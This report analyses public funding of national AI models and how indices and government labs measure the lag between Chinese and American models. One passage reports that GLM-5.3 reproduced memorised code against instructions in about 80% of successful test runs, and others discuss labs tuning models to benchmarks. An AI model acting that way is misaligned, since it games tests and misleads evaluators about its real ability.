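Japan, India, the EU and the UK mainly pay for computing power. Japan's economy ministry has covered part of the computing bills of selected model developers since February 2024 under its GENIAC programme. India's cabinet approved a national AI mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, much of it to rent out chips below the market price. In April 2025 the mission chose Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a national language model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months. Artificial Analysis lists a Sarvam model with 105 billion parameters but has not published a score for it on the new version of its index.

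In February 2025, the European Commission announced an initial plan to mobilise €20 billion for several AI "gigafactories", data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. These are still only plans, so they cannot yet have affected any model's score. The UK opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer with about 5,400 Nvidia chips, in Bristol in July 2025. Its Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million to support British AI. In the United States, a pilot that began in January 2024 gives academic researchers computing time from federal agencies and companies.

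These programmes mostly help universities and small companies. Sarvam's 4,096 chips for half a year are a small allotment for a developer trying to build a frontier model. Of the plans above, only the gigafactories would be large enough to train one on a single site.

### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry announced a contest for a national AI model in June 2025. That August it picked five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. The teams were to share 200 billion won (about $150 million) in chips, data and other help, according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The aim was a model that performed about 95% as well as the world's leading models. Every six months or so, the judges would drop a team and move its resources to the others, until two remained.

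*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the government's total budget for the contest at about $350 million. In the first round, the ministry rented the equivalent of about 3,000 H100 chips from SK Telecom and Naver for the other three teams to use. It spent about $45 million on data, mostly from Korean companies that own books, news articles and broadcasts. It also offered each team about $1.4 million to recruit researchers from abroad, but only Upstage accepted.

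NC AI came last in the first round. The ministry also disqualified Naver because its model used image and audio components from Alibaba's Qwen family, though Kan and colleagues write that the rules on outside components had been unclear until then. Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 employees that had raised only $17 million, won the open place in a supplementary competition.

In August 2026 Motif 3 scored 47 on the version of the Intelligence Index then in use, the highest of the four models. Upstage's Solar Open 2 scored 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 31, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026). Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) puts the leading American models between 61 and 63, so Motif had reached about 75% of the top score. It needed 60 points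 to reach 95%. The newspaper gives 57, but that is 95% of 60, not of 63.

The ministry then eliminated Motif. Benchmarks counted for 40 of 100 points, a panel of experts for 35 and user tests for 25. The gap between the first and last team was 4.0 points on benchmarks, 2.4 among experts and 5.0 among users. Kan and colleagues report that Motif came first on benchmarks and last with both experts and users. It therefore led any rival by at most 4.0 points on benchmarks, and could have trailed one by up to 7.4 on the other two measures combined.

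The ministry argued that the international index gives little information about Korean language, safety or reliability, which the ministry's own benchmark covered. It also asked the assessors about suspicions that a team had trained its model to score well on the index, and they found no evidence of this. Kan and colleagues object that the user tests were not blind, so testers may have favoured famous brands, and that the experts graded vague qualities such as "ecosystem impact". Usability matters for a model that Korean offices are meant to adopt, but tests that show users the maker's name measure it poorly.

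None of the four Korean models has a score on the new index. On the old version, Kan and colleagues place Motif 3 well ahead of two American open models, Inkling and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which both scored 12 on the new index. If that order held, Motif 3 would score above 12, but how far above is a guess.

Whether a model met the 95% target also depended on the version used for scoring. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have met it on 23 October, with 55 points against the leader's 58, but a week later, on the new version, it had 46 against 59, or 78%.

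### From prizes to shares

After Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026, Korean officials concluded that a contest with a few hundred chips per team could not reach the frontier. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government now plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) as a shareholder, possibly in a new company formed by several developers. Participants must match the sum with private money. The goal is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. Officials chose shares over grants so that the public could benefit from any profits.

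The plan includes 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won for training data. The chip budget works out to 390 million won, or about $290,000, per chip. It probably also covers servers, networks and running costs, since servers with Nvidia's B300 chips cost well under $100,000 per chip in most countries at the autumn's prices.

President Lee Jae-myung included the 4.7 trillion won in his 2 November budget speech, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027* (2026). The National Assembly passed the science ministry's 2027 budget a month later. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B* (2026) reports that 9.4 trillion won of it goes to AI, including 4.6 trillion for chips, data and talent. That 4.6 trillion may be largely the same money as the 4.7 trillion in Lee's speech. The government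 has approved the spending, but the money has not yet been spent.

The contest continues alongside the new project, which begins in March 2027. *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) quotes two academics who doubt that Korea needs both. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to use the frontier model once it exists, which would leave little reason to maintain the contest's models. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the contest was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that the frontier will have moved by next year. Ministers answer that the contest's models will serve particular industries.

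### The state as customer

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, though the companies could end up earning much less. Even if the government pays only the market price, such a contract gives a developer income, a demanding user and a reputation that helps it sell to other buyers.

The South Korean government buys models from companies in its own contest. Its science ministry uses one of the contest's models to help review the government's research budget, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government R&D Budget Review Led by AI with Upstage Participation* (2026). SK Telecom has supplied an earlier model for defence uses. The closest Chinese parallel is Z.ai's contracts with state-owned enterprises, though Z.ai's state shareholders reportedly helped it win them.

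### Which pattern China's resembles

China uses all of these instruments, so the closest comparison depends on the policy. Its stakes in DeepSeek look most like France's stake in Mistral, because in both cases public investors bought small shares in a private company and private money supplied much of the rest. Its compute vouchers resemble the Japanese and Indian programmes, and the Big Fund's investments in chip makers resemble the CHIPS Act and the Intel stake. Leading Chinese labs look least like MBZUAI, although Z.ai began as research at a public university.

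South Korea is moving closer to the Chinese approach by taking shares in AI developers instead of giving them support in kind. But Seoul wants to pool its developers' resources, perhaps in one company, while Chinese state investors hold stakes in several competing labs. Seoul can also order 10,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, which Chinese state funds cannot legally do.

China is therefore not the only country that uses state money, but its state investors play a far larger part in financing ordinary start-ups. They supplied about three-quarters of new private equity and venture money in the first half of 2026. Beraja and colleagues traced their investments to more than 9,600 AI firms, while Hillman counted 30 American deals. The House committees have a reasonable case about the breadth of Chinese support. The contrast is much weaker for the frontier labs, where state-linked investors supplied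 19% of the money DeepSeek raised in 2026 and Gulf and Singaporean state funds hold shares in American companies.

### Is public money enough?

| Country | Main public support | Public money | Model | Index 5.0, 30 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip grants and stakes, defence contracts | $26.7 billion in announced stakes, across industries | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 |
| China | Stakes, loans, cheap computing power | About 29.7 billion yuan ($4.4 billion) in DeepSeek alone | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
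| France | Minority stake, loans | Part of €4.7 billion in shares and $830 million in loans | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| UAE | State university | Not stated | K2 Horizon | 18 |
| South Korea | Contest | About $350 million, then $3.5 billion from 2027 | Motif 3 | None; 47 in August, when the leader had 63 |
| India | Cheap chips | $1.25 billion over five years | Sarvam 105B | None |

The public money in the table did not always pay for the model listed beside it. Google pays for Gemini from its own profits, and Moonshot's state funding is mostly unknown.

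Outside the United States and China, no government programme had produced a model near the frontier by late 2026. The public money spent so far has evidently not been enough, though the sums have been small. South Korea's entire contest budget is less than a tenth of what state-linked investors put into DeepSeek in 2026, and the largest foreign plans have yet to pay for a model. Public money also wasn't necessary, since DeepSeek built R1 and the V4 preview before any state fund held its shares.

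Motif is the best evidence that modest public help can matter. Kan and colleagues estimate that computing for Motif 3, including experiments, cost about $15 million, and say the company had access to only 768 Nvidia B200 chips. The ministry's support for contestants at that stage also included 768 of these chips, so the state probably supplied most of what Motif trained on. Kan and colleagues conclude that every major country could afford a good model of its own. That may be right for a model at 75% of the leader's score, but it doesn't follow that every major country could afford to close the remaining gap, because the leaders keep improving and each further point may cost much more than the last.

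The same contest is also evidence against money as the main cause. Four teams competed for public support in the second round, and their scores ranged from 31 to 47. LG and SK Telecom had far more resources of their own than Motif but did worse on the index. Skill, focus and technical choices must explain much of the difference in scores.

Comparing countries is harder than comparing Korean teams. The countries differ in private capital, access to chips, universities and the number of experienced engineers, any of which could explain the ranking. Governments also step in where private investors are scarce, so a weak model from a state programme may reflect the shortage that prompted the programme. Studies of Chinese firms have a similar problem separating the effect of a grant from the reasons for giving it. The programmes also have different aims. MBZUAI wanted models that others can inspect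 and reproduce, and the Korean judges gave most of their points for things other than benchmarks.

Even a perfect match between public spending and model scores would prove little with so few countries. Three countries can be ranked in six ways, so chance alone would put their scores in the same order as their spending one time in six. With five countries it would be one in 120, but fewer than five countries outside China have both a published figure for public spending on a model and a score on the same index.

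South Korea's new project will be a better test of whether public money explains the gap than any comparison between countries. Many of the same developers may take part, with newer chips and about thirteen times as many as Motif had. If they still trail the best Chinese open-weight models by as much as before, a shortage of public money will be a much less convincing explanation.

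## Benchmark indices and how they turn scores into months

Artificial Analysis and other index makers combine the results of many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into the kind of single score compared in the previous section. Analysts then use the scores and release dates of Chinese and American models to estimate the lag in months. Choices at each step account for much of the difference between a gap of "3 per cent" and one of nine months.

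### From many tests to one number

The simplest index is a weighted average, such as the one Artificial Analysis uses. In July 2026, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of its weight, according to the blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Improving a model's coding therefore raises its score on this index more than improving its mathematics by the same amount.

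An average also gives a point on an easy test the same weight as a point on a hard one, and it compares models fairly only if they all took the same tests. That is hard to arrange over several years because benchmarks become saturated, meaning that most models score near the maximum. RedMonk (2026) calls GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fully saturated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. Comparing a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore requires linking different tests together.

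Item response theory does this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests at the same time. In its simplest form, the chance that a model succeeds at a task is

σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. It succeeds 73% of the time if its ability is one unit higher, 88% if it is two units higher, and 27% if it is one unit lower.

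Suppose that three models took two tests, and that only model A took both.

| Model | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 50% |
| B | 50% | not taken |
| C | not taken | 73% |

Let the difficulty of test X be 0. Model B scored 50% on it, so B's ability is 0, and model A scored 73%, so A's ability is 1. Model A scored only 50% on test Y, so Y's difficulty is 1. Model C scored 73% on Y, which puts C one unit above that difficulty, at 2. Models B and C never took the same test, so the comparison between them depends entirely on model A's scores. C is two units ahead of B, and the formula predicts that C would score 88% on test X. Real scores never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that fit them all best.

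Only the difference between θ and δ affects the result. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction, so Epoch had to choose the scale for its Capabilities Index (ECI). It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentages of an ECI score are therefore meaningless. A model at 145.5 scores 3% below GPT-5, but adding 900 to every ability and difficulty would shrink that gap to 0.4% without changing any prediction.

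The ECI combines 41 benchmarks. Epoch published the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and helped write, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google has an interest in where its models rank, but the code is public, so outsiders can rerun it.

Epoch's version of the formula adds a slope, α, for each benchmark, so that the expected score is σ(α(θ − δ)). On a benchmark with a steeper slope, scores rise faster with ability, but over a narrower range. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two equally difficult benchmarks, in which a model that improves from 145 to 150 gains 10 percentage points on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, and 24 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The same difference in ability between a Chinese and an American model can therefore look small or large depending on which benchmark a newspaper cites.

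### Reading a lag off two frontier lines

An analyst plots every model's score against its release date and draws a line for each country tracking its best score so far. Each line rises only when the country releases a better model. The lag at any point on the Chinese line is the horizontal distance back to the American line at the same score. The score gap on a given date is the vertical distance between the two lines.

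In a table that Epoch AI published around the end of 2025, for example, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released on 25 July 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 was the first American model in the table to pass that score, with 146.8. The closest earlier American models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025, with 144.0, and OpenAI's o1 of December 2024, with 142.3. The lag in months still depends on which date one counts from.

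| Counting from | Lag on 25 July 2025 |
|---|---|
| 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3 | 217 days, or 7.1 months |
| 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last American leader that Qwen3 outscored | 122 days, or 4.0 months |
| 16 April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 | 100 days, or 3.3 months |

Epoch reports that the Chinese lag has never been shorter than four months since 2023. Counting from o3's release would give a shorter lag here, so Epoch probably counts from the release of the last leading American model that the Chinese model had matched. Epoch also treats scores within one point of each other as equal.

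The uncertainty in the scores matters more than the choice of date. Epoch's range for Qwen3 runs from 141.9 to 148.4. If the true score were at the bottom, o1 would already have been ahead in December 2024, and the lag would be more than seven months. If it were at the top, Qwen3 would have led every American model in the table released by the time it came out, and there would be no lag. This calculation overstates the uncertainty somewhat because it holds the other models' scores fixed, while errors in the benchmarks affect several models at once.

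Scores also change after publication because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds results, so new data on one model can shift the scores of others. In the table Epoch AI used in May 2026, Qwen3 scored 145.8 and o3 scored 147.3, so the lag between them was unchanged. But o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o3, had moved from 0.3 points below Qwen3 to 1.1 points above it.

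The lag grew for months after July 2025 because Chinese labs released nothing clearly better. Qwen3-Max, which came out in September, also scored 145.3. By 17 December, the time since o3's release had grown from 100 days to 245, or eight months. Epoch averages the lag over every day, so its figure includes these waits between releases. Estimates that measure the lag only on the day a Chinese model comes out exclude the waits and tend to be shorter.

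### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

Epoch publishes two averages, one comparing all Chinese models with all American ones and the other comparing open-weight models from any country with closed models. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* charts how many months earlier a closed model had reached each leading open model's score on Artificial Analysis's index. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla fitted trends to data on the length of tasks that models can complete. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, compared scores on LiveBench, a collection of questions, puzzles and tasks.

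| Date | Estimate by | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI, average since 2023 | 3 months, 7 points |
| About December 2025 | Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, ECI, average since 2023 | 7 months, range 4 to 14 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, ECI, average since January | 4 months, 8 points |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis | 3.4 months |
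| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Kimi K3, ECI | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Open-weight and closed models, task length | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Anthropic's best, LiveBench | 3% |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity tests | 6 to 7 months |
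| November 2026 | Artificial Analysis | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 | 47 points against 65 |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Open-weight models at release, one early version of an index | About 2 to 6 months |

Epoch's latest figure for general ability dates from May, since its October update covers only cybersecurity. In that update, GLM-5.3 matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware described the result as a gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is broader than what Epoch measured. In September, Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind at working out furniture assembly from photographs, a test of spatial reasoning.

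The four-month lag in May depends on a lenient rule. Epoch refits the index many times on resampled data and counts an open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if the open model scores higher in as few as 5% of those refits. When Epoch required the open model's main estimate to be higher than the leader's, the lag rose to six months.

### Why the estimates differ

The lag measured for a single model can be several times longer on one set of tests than on another. Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, it scored between Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days older, and Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days older. For the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 from the first benchmark results, which put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, both more than four months older. When scaling01 fitted smooth trends to each country's leading models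 instead of using neighbouring models, the lags were 2.9 months on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 months on the ECI.

If these trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on Artificial Analysis's index but never catch up on the ECI. Kimi K3 did well on the agentic and coding tasks that dominate the first index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that counts towards the ECI, it scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

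GLM-5.2 had a similar split result a month earlier. It matched GPT-5.4 from March 2026 by yaroslavvb's reading of Artificial Analysis's index, but CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged it similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

Developers also choose which test results to publish. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four of the 35 tested vision or agentic work, and none tested long documents, cybersecurity or biology. The results support a claim about coding and agents, but scaling01 rightly objects to using them to judge the whole model.

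Two models with the same index score may be far apart on one test, even when the choice of tests is reasonable. For this reason, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued for publishing the scores of the Olmo models he worked on without averaging them. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, he judged Z.ai's model likely to be narrower than Claude Fable or GPT Sol, despite their similar scores.

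Bloomberg Intelligence's "3 per cent" is a score gap expressed as a percentage. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8% of the higher score. Lea put the gap at about 9% in May and 15% earlier in 2026. Comparing the points each model lost is equally correct. If 100 is a perfect score, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points, 14% more than the 16.6 lost by Anthropic's.

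Percentage gaps also shrink as scores approach 100%, whether or not the models are becoming more alike. On ARC-AGI, with Epoch's estimates of its slope and difficulty, an improvement from 145 to 150 on the ECI adds 24 percentage points, but an improvement from 165 to 170 adds only one, because the model already scores about 98%. To limit this problem, Epoch includes a model in the ECI only if at least four of its benchmark scores fall between 10% and 90%.

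Two other figures close to 3% appeared in 2026. Mozilla announced in July that the gap between open models and the top proprietary systems had narrowed to 3%, and Stanford's 2.7% comes from users' votes. The agreement among the three is weak evidence, because the figures come from different tests and compare different sets of models.

Artificial Analysis changed its scale repeatedly during the year. On 30 April it gave GPT-5.5 60 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 52, according to its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By June, when GLM-5.2 came out, they had 55 and 44, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. Neither model had changed, but the gap between them had grown from 8 points to 11. In August GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both scored 60, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. But on 23 October Kimi K3.1 Pro, a further-trained Kimi K3,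 scored only 55, so the scale had evidently changed again. Version 5.0 followed a week later.

The gap between the leader and the best Chinese model was 6 points in April and 3 in both August and October. It had widened to 18 by late November, but 10 of those 15 extra points came in the week version 5.0 arrived. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models trailed further on the tests Artificial Analysis had added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

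Raschka's fixed version avoids these jumps but ties his series to older tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, calls it a mistake to measure all historical models with a single set of benchmarks. People design a benchmark to separate the models of their time, then labs improve on it until it saturates and attention moves to a new one. A follower can therefore match a leader on old tests while trailing on new ones. This is roughly what happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which equalled Claude Fable 5.1 on Raschka's fixed version but was 13 points behind the leader on version 5.0. The ECI handles the problem better because it connects old and new tests through models that were tested on both, but its scores keep changing by a point or two.

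Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different groups of models. Epoch found an average lag of three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models, although both averages start in 2023 and use the ECI. Meta's Llama models were American and open-weight, so in the early years they shortened the open-weight lag but not the Chinese one. No Chinese model passed GPT-4, released in March 2023, until May 2024, and that 14-month lag is the longest in Epoch's range. Epoch may also have used a more lenient rule for open models. By 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, so the two lags were nearly the same. They will diverge again if more Chinese labs withhold the weights of their best models, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max.

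A frontier line also represents each country by its best model, which may differ from test to test. In autumn 2026 the best Chinese model was DeepSeek V4.1-Flash on LiveBench and Kimi K3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's index. Combining the best Chinese results from every test makes China look stronger than any single model a customer can use, and the same is true for the United States. The line also doesn't show how many strong models a country has. V4.1-Flash was 3% behind the leader on LiveBench, but it ranked sixth, and only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

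Individual labs also improve at different rates. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai was gaining about 16 ECI points a year, compared with 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot. It put Anthropic's gain at 18, or 25 if the restricted Mythos Preview model is included. Anthropic accounts for much of the American lead in these trends, so a slower year there could change the forecast for the whole country.

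### Published questions and tuning for tests

Many benchmark questions are public, and models train on text from the internet. A model that has seen a question and its answer may repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to 20, spread proportionally across those it can and cannot solve. It will score 68, because 8 of the memorised answers are to questions it cannot solve. Labs can also train a model on tasks that resemble a known test, and the model may then improve at that kind of task and little else.

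Labs in every country tune their models to benchmarks. Interconnects reports that many companies buy training data for the benchmarks where they are behind, and calls subtle tuning the industry standard. Tuning distorts the estimated lag between Chinese and Western models only if one side does more of it.

The best evidence that open-weight labs tune their models to benchmarks more than closed labs do comes from private tests, whose questions labs cannot study. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, and finds open models four to six months behind on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. Its data set is small, with about 110 results, or six or seven per benchmark. The private tests may also cover skills on which open models are weaker, such as difficult mathematics. Epoch nevertheless draws the same conclusion and warns that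 its own estimate of a four-month lag may be too low.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's fall from 55 to 46 on version 5.0 could mean that Moonshot had tuned the model for the old tests. It could equally mean that the new version gives more weight to things Kimi has never done well, such as declining questions it can't answer correctly. To tell which, a tester would need to give the models new questions of the old kinds and compare how far each model's score drops.

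The first results available to index makers are often the developers' own, and Epoch AI acknowledges that labs may report only the tests on which their models do well. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are good.

### Models nobody outside can test

A lag based on release dates depends on when the public got a model, and labs finish models some time before that. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. The company launched it to selected partners on 7 April. On 9 June it publicly released Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates has about the same ability. The public therefore got that level of ability about three and a half months after Anthropic's employees did.

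The effect on the lag can be worked out. Let h(US) be the time an American lab holds a model before release, and h(CN) the time a Chinese lab holds its own. The lag between the dates on which the models existed is then

lag at release + h(US) − h(CN)

If American labs hold their models for three months before release and Chinese labs for one, the true lag is two months longer than the published one. If both hold them for three months, the published lag is right. Chinese labs also delay releases. For example, Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks, although customers could use the model online sooner. scaling01 thinks that American labs test for longer and that this might add a month to the lag.

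The only holding time that affects the backward-looking lag is how long the American model that first reached the Chinese model's level was held before release. Kimi K3 matched GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4, so a secret model far above that level would not lengthen the lag. It would widen the score gap and delay the date when Chinese models catch up with the real frontier. On the trend that scaling01 fitted in July, Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's estimated score of 161 in March 2027, 11 months after that model's launch.

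### Measuring by the length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a range of tasks and estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. This length, called the time horizon, has been doubling about every four months in software work, according to scaling01. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still held in May 2026, the eight-point gap between open and closed models meant closed models could handle tasks about three times as long.

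METR has published few measurements of Chinese models. The first version of its data included DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, both from 2025, but the current version, 1.1, contained no Chinese models around April 2026, according to louismegatron, a LessWrong commenter. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it has limited capacity and skips some releases. Mozilla's estimate of 4.4 months, published in September, therefore rests on few Chinese results unless METR added several over the summer. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has called the report partly advocacy, though the estimate is close to Epoch's.

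Using the older data, louismegatron argues that Chinese models could match American ones if users ran them twice, which would still be cheaper. A model that succeeds with probability p succeeds at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 50% chance becomes 75% after two attempts. This formula holds only if each attempt at a task has the same independent chance of success. A model that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half also scores 50%, but a second attempt adds nothing. The user also has to recognise which attempt worked, which is easy for a program with automatic checks and hard for a legal memo.

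Lyptus Research applied the same approach to cyberattacks, using 291 tasks, and found open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones, The Decoder reports. The number of tokens allowed per task can change the result substantially. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million increased its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the recent pace of progress, with time horizons doubling every 5.7 months, an improvement of that size would take about ten months, which is longer than the lag between open and closed models.

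## Government laboratory tests of Chinese models

Epoch AI found that open-weight models appeared nearly twice as far behind on private benchmarks as on public ones, but it had few results to work with. Government laboratories can take this approach further because they write some of their own tests and run the models themselves under matched conditions. An American and a British laboratory published estimates of the lag in 2026.

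### The two institutes

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the AI industry's main point of contact in the US government. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI must also assess how widely people use foreign AI, the state of international competition, and whether foreign models have security flaws or spread foreign influence.

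The AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the UK's science ministry, studies what advanced AI can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. It has tracked the cyber abilities of frontier models since 2023. AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones. In 2026 this amounted to comparing Chinese models with American ones, because the leading open-weight models it tested were Chinese.

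Both institutes have tested American models with some safeguards switched off, so that a refusal doesn't count as a lack of ability. The public can't use those versions, so the gap in cyber skills between publicly available Chinese and American models may be smaller than the gap the institutes measure.

### Choosing the tests first

Suppose two models are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning any test. One model's developer runs ten tests, then picks five to publish. If its model won at least five, which happens 62% of the time, the developer can report five wins out of five. A tester who chose five tests beforehand would see five wins only 3% of the time. The developer's published results would be accurate, but they would make its model look better than the other.

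CAISI (2026) fixed its list of benchmarks before it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and says it did not choose any based on results. Outsiders could confirm this only if CAISI published its lists before each round of testing.

Some of CAISI's tests also use unpublished questions, which guards against memorisation. The security firm Irregular told Z.ai's GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, but the model repeatedly did so, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorised code played a part in roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A test that records only whether the model succeeded would have counted all of those runs as evidence of skill.

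### DeepSeek V4 Pro: eight months or two?

CAISI tested Chinese models twice before evaluating V4. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. In December 2025 it found Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1. K2 Thinking solved 93% of one set of mathematics problems, slightly more than GPT-5, but only 40% of a set of cybersecurity challenges, where GPT-5 solved 73.5%.

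CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains and published the results on 1 May 2026. Two benchmarks were held out. One was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning test. Only a few outside parties may have seen that part. The other was PortBench, which CAISI built. In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

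| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (held out) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 79% | 63% | – | 46% |
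| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall score | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI calculates the overall score using item response theory, as Epoch does for its index. It weights each domain equally, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the table, so that test probably counted about three times as much as any one mathematics test. As on Epoch's scale, only differences between scores matter, and a model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task.

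GPT-5.5 scored 460 points more than V4. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12.5 times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. Given the margins of error on the two scores, its odds could be roughly 10 to 16 times V4's.

No benchmark in the table shows a gap as large as 50% against 93%, because the odds ratio applies to single tasks and a benchmark mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Suppose V4 solves half of a benchmark's tasks 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time, for an average of 50%. With 12.5 times the odds, GPT-5.5 would solve nearly all of the easy tasks and about 40% of the hard ones, for an average of about 70%, so the gap would be about 20 percentage points instead of 43.

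CAISI concluded that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. DeepSeek reported that V4 was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, all four in science or mathematics, and trailed it by one point on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appeared in DeepSeek's report.

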